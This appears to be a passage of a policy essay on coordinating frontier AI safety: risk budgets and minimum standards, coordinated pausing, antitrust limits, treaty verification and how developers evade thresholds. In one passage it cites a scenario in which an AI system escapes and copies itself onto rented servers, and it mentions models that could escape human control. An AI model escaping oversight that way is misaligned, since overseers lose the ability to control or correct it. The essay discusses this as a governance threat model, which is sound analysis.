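No law in force or about to take effect limits total risk. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under both the Act and the Code of Practice, each company assesses the risks of its own models, not of all companies' models together. Companies largely decide for themselves which risks are acceptable, and METR (2025) offers them a framework template that includes a section on how to determine this.

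California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days. Anterola and colleagues point out that a company breaks this part of the law only by failing to follow its own framework. There is no shared standard it could be penalised for missing. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. This will help to spot trends, but a count of past incidents does not estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

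New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026). Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but they will not stop several companies from each taking a risk that is acceptable on its own.

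These state laws set common minimum standards more for disclosure than for safety. A careful developer and a lax one can both comply by publishing what they intend to do and then doing it. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that even the more complete frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds. Without those thresholds, regulators could not add up the permitted risks even if the laws required it.

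The legal definition of a catastrophe improves on some companies' definitions because it can cover a model even if another model could have enabled the same disaster. California and New York cover risks that "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Meta's "uniquely enable" rule would exclude a model if another would have enabled the same disaster. But California counts only harm from a single incident, so its definition leaves out damage that builds up through many small events.

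Some proposals would go further. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, wants the federal government to set binding standards for developers' frameworks at regular intervals, examine the companies and publish an annual aggregate report. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes Anthropic's proposal for a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The evaluator in OpenAI's competing proposal could not block a release. The power to block models would make it possible to enforce a common minimum standard, and a regulator would also need it to enforce a limit on total risk. But that power alone would not limit the total, because any number of models could pass the test.

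### What each remedy can fix

A floor or a budget in one country does little to limit the risk from developers elsewhere. If E failed to get permits and moved its work to a country without limits, its 0.5% risk would add to the 1% the regulator had allowed. A floor gives developers less reason to leave if it costs them little and applies to anyone who sells in the country, as the EU's Act does. A budget that shuts some developers out entirely gives them a much stronger reason to leave. A worldwide limit would need an agreement between states.

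Common standards and a total limit on risk can both make developers less tempted to race for the sake of safety. A minimum standard that credibly made a rival's AI as safe as a developer's own would remove the saviour premium in Tan's model. It would not change the commercial or military rewards of being first, which require other measures, such as liability and sharing the winner's gains.

The table assumes that the rules cover every developer in the countries that adopt them, and that developers don't find ways around the tests.

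| What goes wrong | Common floor | Risk budget |
|---|---|---|
| Risks accumulate | Partly: it lowers the risk from each careless developer, but not the number of developers | Yes, if the estimates are sound |
| The most optimistic judgment prevails | Yes, for dangers that a shared test can detect | Partly: the regulator can correct optimistic estimates, but an auction favours them |
| Baselines drift | Yes, if the standard is fixed | Yes, if the total is fixed |
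| Restraint displaces activity | Partly: careless developers gain no advantage at home, but can still move abroad | No, unless it is worldwide; it may push excluded developers abroad |
| Fear of a careless rival leads to pre-emption | Partly: the rival is less dangerous, but the prize is the same | Partly with equal shares or an auction; first come, first served makes it worse |

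## How could developers and states agree to stop together?

Minimum standards and risk budgets let development continue within limits. Developers or states that think no existing safeguard is good enough may want to stop altogether, but most will stop only if the others do. The table shows one side's payoffs in a simple two-sided version of this problem.

| | The other side stops | The other side goes on |
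|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 10 | 0 |
| **Go on** | 7 | 4 |

This is a stag hunt, also called an assurance game, so each side does best by copying the other. If p is the probability that the other side will stop, stopping is worth 10p and continuing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). Stopping is therefore better if p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

The general rule depends on two amounts. G is what a side gains by joining a halt instead of exploiting it, here 10 − 7 = 3. L is what it loses by stopping while the other goes on, here 4 − 0 = 4. A side should stop if

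p > L / (L + G)

A halt is harder to start when it needs more participants. If a halt requires all five developers to join, each must be 57% confident that the other four will all stop. If their decisions are independent, that means being about 87% confident in each of the others.

Inspections can lower the threshold without making anyone more trustworthy. If a side that stopped would discover cheating early and could restart, it might lose 1 instead of 4 when deceived, and 25% confidence would be enough. Early discovery also reduces the cheater's payoff from going on alone. If that payoff falls from 7 to 5, the threshold falls further, to 17%.

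If going on alone is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement has to make cheating costly.

### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose a procedure for companies that starts when a test finds a dangerous capability. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, does not deploy it, and pauses work on similar models.
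3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach a safety threshold.

During the pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research papers. They can't restrict access to a model once its weights are public, so Alaga and Schuett ask participants not to publish the weights of frontier models.

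They do not say what counts as a "similar" model. This is a serious gap because a narrow definition would let rivals continue after small changes, while a broad one could halt most of the industry whenever one model failed a test.

OpenAI took something like the second step in the summer of 2026, when it paused some training while it strengthened Astra's safeguards. The third step is still missing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, but no procedure required any of them to pause.

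Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Why developers would pause | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after test results come out | Whistleblowers and the public |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers |
| Mutual auditor | Agreements with one auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A law with fines | A regulator |

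They like the voluntary version least, since even one developer that stays out might cause severe harm. A contract is better, but a developer could pay the penalty and carry on, so they suggest large penalties linked to revenue. They find the mutual auditor especially promising because it combines consistent tests with a realistic chance of adoption. Eventually they want a legal requirement, though they expect legislation to be slow and companies to lobby for weaker rules.

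Companies may not want to give a single mutual auditor the power to stop their most valuable work. Tests designed to bring out dangerous behaviour can also be dangerous themselves if the auditor is careless. And a company in the lead might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold its rivals back.

Alaga and Schuett thought the worry that China would catch up during a pause was overblown. They gave three reasons: pauses would be short, US export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction. The third reason has become less convincing, because Chinese companies now build some of the strongest open-weight models.

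### Is a joint pause legal?

Companies that agree to slow down may, like a cartel, be agreeing to offer customers less than they would under competition. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that US courts may not accept a public benefit as a defence. They suggest that developers make separate commitments without discussing them, or relay warnings through an auditor instead of communicating directly.

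On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Six days later, four subscribers brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, largely through those public statements, and that customers would get less for their money, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their lead lawyer accepts that AI could kill everyone, but says private deals between companies are the wrong way to control it.

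Amodei suggested that the government issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

US officials have responded skeptically. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a halt among the leading companies could preserve their lead over smaller competitors. But this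 is mainly a reason for someone other than the companies to set the terms of a halt.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks companies already have more freedom to coordinate than the debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he says several existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. These routes probably help more with sharing test results than with agreeing to train less. A pause required by law would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because companies would be obeying a statute instead of making a deal with each other.

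### "We will if they will"

A conditional commitment can remove the fear of stopping alone. A developer that promises to stop only if its rivals stop too will never end up with the payoff of 0, as long as someone can reliably tell whether the rivals have stopped. The developer then has to trust whoever makes that judgment, but it doesn't have to trust its rivals' intentions.

Such promises can start a chain reaction. For example, developer A might promise to stop whatever the others do, B to stop once one other developer has, C once two have, D once three have, and E once four have. A stops, which leads B to stop, then C, D and E. But if A instead waits for one other developer to stop first, nobody stops. All five would still join a complete halt, but a small change in A's policy has prevented it.

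The five are stuck because each promise depends on what others have already done. They could instead give their promises to an auditor, who would set a common date once enough of them had signed to satisfy everyone's conditions. The Paris Agreement on climate change worked in a similar way, taking effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. Early members did not have to act alone, and no single country could block the agreement.

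Existing promises in AI are harder to combine. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors, in Appendix A of its policy, doesn't apply if one relevant rival is careless. A developer can also make a promise that it never expects to have to keep, and outsiders may not find out whether the developer was sincere until its rivals agree. A promise is more credible if the developer names the rivals concerned and says what evidence would show that they had stopped.

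Amodei's September plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed to only the first without waiting for others. First, a company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step makes sense to take alone because the same evaluators could later confirm that a company had kept its side of a joint agreement. Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators by November.

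### Draft agreements between states

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that a halt must cover every country. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. The six-month estimate is close to Epoch AI's finding, listed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023.

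The MIRI draft restricts both chips and research. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the amount that triggers stricter duties under the EU's AI Act. Countries would also have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring. This helps enforce the training limit, because clusters small enough to escape monitoring would reach it slowly. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, 16 of them would take five years to reach the limit, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 would take a month.

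A limit on computation becomes weaker as training methods improve. If researchers could cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, after four years a permitted training run could achieve what would take 81 times as much computation today. This is one reason to restrict research as well as chips.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to enforce that part of the agreement. Companies could keep serving their existing models, but would have to stop research into frontier capabilities. States might also ban research that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training one model across many separate sites. The paper does not say exactly where to draw the line between permitted and banned research. Drawing it would be difficult because some safety techniques also make models more capable.

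The AI Futures Project's Plan A would allow much more development. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are the easiest to find. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the EU's trigger, would occupy about 145,000 H100 chips for 100 days at the speed per chip assumed earlier. Including cooling, the chips would draw roughly 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need less than 2 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

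| What inspectors want to know | Can they find out with today's methods? |
|---|---|
| Where the largest data centres are | Mostly, from satellite images and electricity use |
| How many chips a declared data centre contains | Yes, if its owner lets inspectors in |
| Whether those chips are training a new model or serving an old one | Only with deep access, which may expose company or state secrets |
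| Whether a country has a small hidden cluster | Not reliably |
| Whether researchers are secretly improving training methods | Rarely, and mainly through whistleblowers, interviews or spying |

States could also count new chips at the factory, since only a few factories can produce the most advanced ones. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Researchers have proposed hardware that would report or restrict what a chip does, but states would have to trust its design and install it across existing data centres.

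Training a model is hard to tell apart from serving it to customers from outside the building, because much of modern training consists of a model producing answers and another program grading them. An inspector with access to the software could tell the difference, but a government might refuse that access at a military site.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows what inspections can achieve and how a state can get around them. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and monitored a missile plant in each country around the clock.

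The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019. According to US intelligence, Russia had developed the missile by combining two kinds of test that could each look legal. It tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed in some cases, and at short range from a mobile one.

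AI would be harder to inspect than these missiles. A data centre that has stopped training still contains its chips, unlike a missile that has been destroyed, and its owner can keep using them for permitted work. A state could combine activities that look legal in the same way, for example by developing a training method in a small permitted project and later applying it in a data centre that officially only serves customers.

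An AI pause also becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that if the supply of computing power keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can advance faster. Say a secret project would need a year of computation to gain a dangerous lead, and computing power doubles every year. After five years, the length of the pause in Plan A, the same project would need only 11 days. Inspectors who take 60 days to discover cheating would catch the project in time at first, but would be too slow after about two and a half years. States could limit chip production to slow the growth in computing power, or inspect more often as the pause went on.

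In the paper's model, a pause benefits both countries by reducing the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development. These gains could justify the cost of verification. But each country still has an incentive to advance secretly, which makes the situation closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to the assurance game above. Even if both countries intended to comply when they signed, the agreement would need a serious chance of detecting secret development.

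Waiting for better inspection methods is also risky. MIRI warns in its draft that some developments in AI could make reliable monitoring impossible. A training method that needed far fewer chips would be one example.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how states might come to want an agreement. In one scenario, an AI system escapes and copies itself onto rented servers. Governments manage to delete every copy, recognise the escape as a warning and begin to negotiate. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a much smaller warning, and so far it has led to more talk of slowing down than of stopping.

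### Who supported a joint halt in late 2026?

The leading companies support slowing down together, but they have not agreed to stop. In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, and proposed that developers find ways to verify that their rivals had done so. *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments must instead ultimately decide the rules, and that no single company should determine the pace.

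By September the two positions were closer. Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies' proposals depended on mutual action and, to some extent, on regulation. They name competition, profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. OpenAI had said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, which removed one source of pressure to move fast.

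Amodei says pacing does not mean halting. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. In November he still rejected a general halt, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He also proposed legislating speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.

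The US government has preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

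The United States and China have taken a small step towards sharing warnings. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel could carry the warnings that a coordinated pause requires, but neither country promised to pause after receiving one. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi Jinping, who said the technology must develop under human control.

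Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement covers how armies use AI and does not limit how capable it may become. Xi's call for coordination is more encouraging than Trump's refusal, but it is not an offer to stop.

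Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to the magazine Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026). In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. Either ban would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

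An American ban would not bind developers in other countries, but it could make an agreement with China easier to reach. A president can credibly promise a joint halt only if the government has the power to stop its own companies. The suspension of Fable 5 suggests that the government already has some power over releases, but stopping a training run inside a company's own data centre would require much closer supervision.

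## How would developers and states adapt to shared rules?

When a rule binds every developer, each has a reason to look for the easiest way to deal with it. A company can stay just below the threshold where a duty begins, avoid finding the danger that triggers the duty, act before the rule takes effect, or move the work to a place or form that the rule doesn't cover. Much of this is legal, and economists have measured all four responses in other fields.

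The best evidence from AI on how developers and states would adapt to shared rules comes from US controls on advanced chips. One state imposes these controls on another's companies, so evasion is probably more common than it would be under a rule both governments had agreed to enforce.

### Staying just below the threshold

Suppose a safety duty costs $20 million and applies in full once a model's training exceeds a computation threshold, and each 1% of computation above the threshold is worth $1 million to the developer. A developer that would otherwise have exceeded the threshold by 15% would gain $15 million but spend $20 million on the duty, so it limits training to just below the threshold.

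Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found more than twice as many manufacturing firms with 49 employees as with 50. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Later work by Philippe Askenazy and colleagues suggests that some of these firms under-reported their staff.

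Chip makers have done the same thing with AI hardware. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections. The 2023 rule changed the criteria. It also required exporters to notify the government about certain chips just below the restricted level, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

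With this buffer, the same problem recurred at a lower threshold. The new measure, total processing performance (TPP), is roughly a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which controls began for a chip of its density. The H20 was also good at running trained models because it had more memory bandwidth than the far more powerful H100. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway.

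Nobody appears to have measured the same effect for AI models. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is the obvious place to look for it. The US AI Diffusion Rule set another threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the government never enforced the rule and has now rescinded it. The leading developers use far too much computation to stay below the EU's threshold, so any bunching would probably be among smaller companies. They could stay below it by training a smaller model and letting it compute for longer on each question.

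A start-up with billions in investment and no product falls below New York's $500 million revenue threshold, however dangerous its research.

Staying below a threshold is harmless if the threshold measures danger directly. A developer that avoids a biology threshold by making its model worse at designing pathogens has achieved the rule's purpose. Thresholds based on proxies such as computation, chip speed and revenue are a problem because a developer can reduce the proxy without reducing the danger.

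A regulator can weaken the incentive to stay under the line by phasing the duty in. If the cost of the $20 million duty rose by $0.5 million for each 1% over the line, reaching the full amount at 40% over, developers would always gain more from going over than they spent on the duty. Models less than 40% over the line would then have weaker safeguards. Starting the phase-in below the line would avoid this, but would impose duties on developers that now have none.

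### Not finding the danger

A rule that imposes a duty only after a developer finds a danger gives developers a reason to avoid testing. For example, a developer would have a financial reason to skip a test if it saw a 40% chance that the result would show its model to be dangerous and force a delay costing $2 billion.

| How the rule treats an untested model | Expected cost of testing | Cost of not testing |
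|---|---|---|
| As safe | $0.8 billion | 0 |
| As dangerous | $0.8 billion | $2 billion |

A developer that has to test can still choose an easy test, or read an unclear result as a pass.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that these auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. In their experiment, some factories were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to rechecks. At these factories, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and pollution fell too.

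Anthropic has described a similar pressure under its old policy, when crossing a higher threshold could have meant a pause. According to Williams and Freund, one of the company's reasons for rewriting the policy in February was that more severe consequences create a stronger incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Karnofsky says he felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

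Test results were often ambiguous, so the pressure could influence how they were interpreted. Anthropic says it took the cautious course in unclear cases and added the safeguards, as it did for Claude Opus 4. But those safeguards were affordable, so this is weak evidence about what it would have done if caution had meant stopping.

Two of the figures reported earlier, for Claude Opus 4.5's help with laboratory plans and for the acceleration of Anthropic's research, were 1.97, just below a threshold of 2. This looks suspicious but proves nothing, because METR made the second calculation itself and two near misses can easily be chance. Economists could detect the bunching in France because they had data on many thousands of firms, but frontier AI produces only a handful of results a year.

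The argument for Anthropic's new approach is that people write more honestly when a bad finding doesn't automatically stop the company. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its overall risk every three to six months, whatever the level. Its announcement in November that it had met the threshold for automated research fits this argument. Under the old policy, the same finding would probably have required protection against state-backed thieves, or a pause. But Anthropic made the announcement in a stock-market filing, so it may have been candid because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors.

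Requiring developers only to report danger can make them more honest but leave more dangerous models in use. Suppose ten companies each have a dangerous model. Under a rule that forces a pause, three admit it and pause. Under a rule that requires only a report, nine admit it but only one pauses. The public learns about six more dangerous models, but two more stay in use. The second rule is better only if nine admissions lead governments or customers to do something that three would not.

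A company that writes its own thresholds can also remove them. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's rewrite dropped a lower threshold for automated research. Under that threshold, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

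Judging by the evidence from Gujarat, one remedy is for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 66% to 75% said the same of whistleblower protections. But the survey assumed competent regulators and good execution, which are hard to achieve, and fewer than 8% of the experts worked in industry. Assigned auditors would also need access to closely guarded company secrets, and Anthropic argues that there are not yet well-established organisations to do this work.

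The other remedy, shown in the second row of the table, is to treat a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. This gives developers a reason to test, but it works badly when tests are inconclusive. In the example, 60% of models are harmless, so if the test failed to clear half of them, 30% of all models would be delayed needlessly. The real figure could be higher, given how ambiguous Anthropic found its own tests. I still expect regulators to need some version of this default for the most serious dangers, because otherwise the developers that test least would have the lightest duties.

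### Rushing before the rule starts

When people expect a rule to restrict them, they have a reason to act before it applies. US law restricts logging where the red-cockaded woodpecker lives, an endangered bird that nests in old pines. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael (2003) studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and to cut them younger. The law had given landowners a reason to destroy the bird's potential habitat before woodpeckers arrived.

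Chinese companies similarly tried to secure AI chips in November 2026, when a scandal at Nvidia made tighter US rules seem likely. They could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in other countries. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas chips and that other companies had contacted data centres about reserving them. The report does not show how much capacity they obtained.

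They had little time, because the US government filed its new rule four days after that report, and the rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already supplied Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power have 90 days to get a licence. A last-minute contract therefore provided about three months of access, which is long enough for a training run.

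Acting quickly also has drawbacks. The public can comment on the rule only after it has taken effect, with comments due by January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster warns that some of the changes were unexpected and will have major effects on many industries. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba said it was still working out how the rule would affect its plans to build data centres abroad.

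Exemptions for existing models could also encourage developers to rush releases. The EU's AI Act gave developers until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models into line if they had released them before August 2, 2025. There is little sign that this changed release dates. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the cutoff. This is probably because AI models become obsolete within months, so even a permanent exemption for one would soon lose most of its value.

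If governments announced a ban on publishing dangerous model weights a year before it took effect, a developer that opposed the ban could publish its weights in the meantime, and nobody could recall them. Similarly, if regulators set a risk budget and gave out permits according to past activity, developers would be encouraged to expand before regulators measured that activity. No government has tried either rule, so these are predictions.

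Regulators can remove much of the incentive to act early by using a cut-off date before the announcement. Developers would then object, with some justification, that they had followed the law as it stood. The US government eventually offered landowners a gentler solution called a safe harbour agreement. An owner who looks after the woodpeckers already on the land faces no new restrictions if more arrive. This removes the reason to cut timber early, but the government gives up the right to protect the additional birds.

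### Moving the work

When the United States tightened its air pollution laws, some production went abroad. Rema Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and Foreign Direct Investment*, found that the rules led the multinationals they covered to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

Access to chips is the clearest case in AI. The first US controls, in October 2022, restricted shipments to China. A year later the government extended them to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Even so, Quartz (2026) describes a dispute over whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that the licence requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS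 Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Renting chips avoided the problem, because the Chinese company never received one. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a data centre in Norway run by the British company Nscale. The subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance directly. In August 2026 a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented such chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

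The November rule closes most of this gap, four years after the first controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 760 H100 chips or 330 newer B200s, so ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway would be about six times the limit.

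A Chinese developer could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of ten data centres, so the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to work as one. This works well for large training runs, which need fast links between chips. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take just over a year to reach even the EU's 10²⁵ operations. A company that only wants to run finished models can more easily spread its work across separate sites. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, but this doesn't show that anyone has split up a data centre to avoid the rule.

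Rules based on ownership instead of location are harder to evade, but someone has to find out who the owner is. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies in the restricted countries must identify their end users. A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which could encourage suppliers not to ask. US export law limits this by treating deliberate disregard of the facts as knowledge.

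Some of the burden falls on other countries. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though US companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. This may work for a country that controls chips in high demand, but few other countries could make such a threat.

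Smuggling also continues. A week before the new rule, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* black-market prices of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. Because smuggled chips are available but expensive, the controls can slow Chinese developers without stopping them. In the longer run, the controls give Chinese companies more reason to develop their own chips, which Washington cannot license. Alibaba already makes one that its chief executive calls the most powerful in China.

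### Keeping a system in-house

A developer can also avoid a rule about releases without moving, by using the model only within the company. This removes the risk from outside users but leaves the risk that the model escapes or that someone steals it. Internal use may also add to the danger, because the company can use the model to build stronger ones. The model behind OpenAI's September delay was internal.

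There is no public evidence that a company has kept a model in-house to avoid a legal duty. Companies have other reasons to keep models in-house, including safety, cost and secrecy. A rule that made release much more expensive but did not cover internal use would increase the incentive to do so.

Anthropic's risk reports partly address this by covering internal models, but only when the company decides that these could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. A law could apply from the start of training or from the first internal use. Regulators would then have to act before anyone knew what the model could do, so the rule would burden many harmless projects. Inspectors would also need regular access to a company's most secret work. Military projects would be the hardest to cover, since they might never release anything and their governments could refuse inspections.

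## What can go wrong when everyone follows the same rule?

Even if every developer fully obeys a shared rule, without hiding models or moving work abroad, the rule itself can be wrong, in which case they all make the same mistake.

Suppose five developers have each built a dangerous model, and each uses a test that misses the danger 10% of the time. If they use five different tests with independent errors, the chance that at least one dangerous model passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The chance that all five pass is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If they all use the same test, and it misses the danger either in every model or in none, both chances are 10%.

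| Dangerous releases needed for a catastrophe | Risk with five different tests | Risk with one shared test |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 10% |
| Two | 8.1% | 10% |
| Three | 0.9% | 10% |
| Five | 0.001% | 10% |

The shared test is much safer if one release is enough to cause a catastrophe, as it might be with a model that could escape human control, but it is the worse choice if a catastrophe requires two or more releases.

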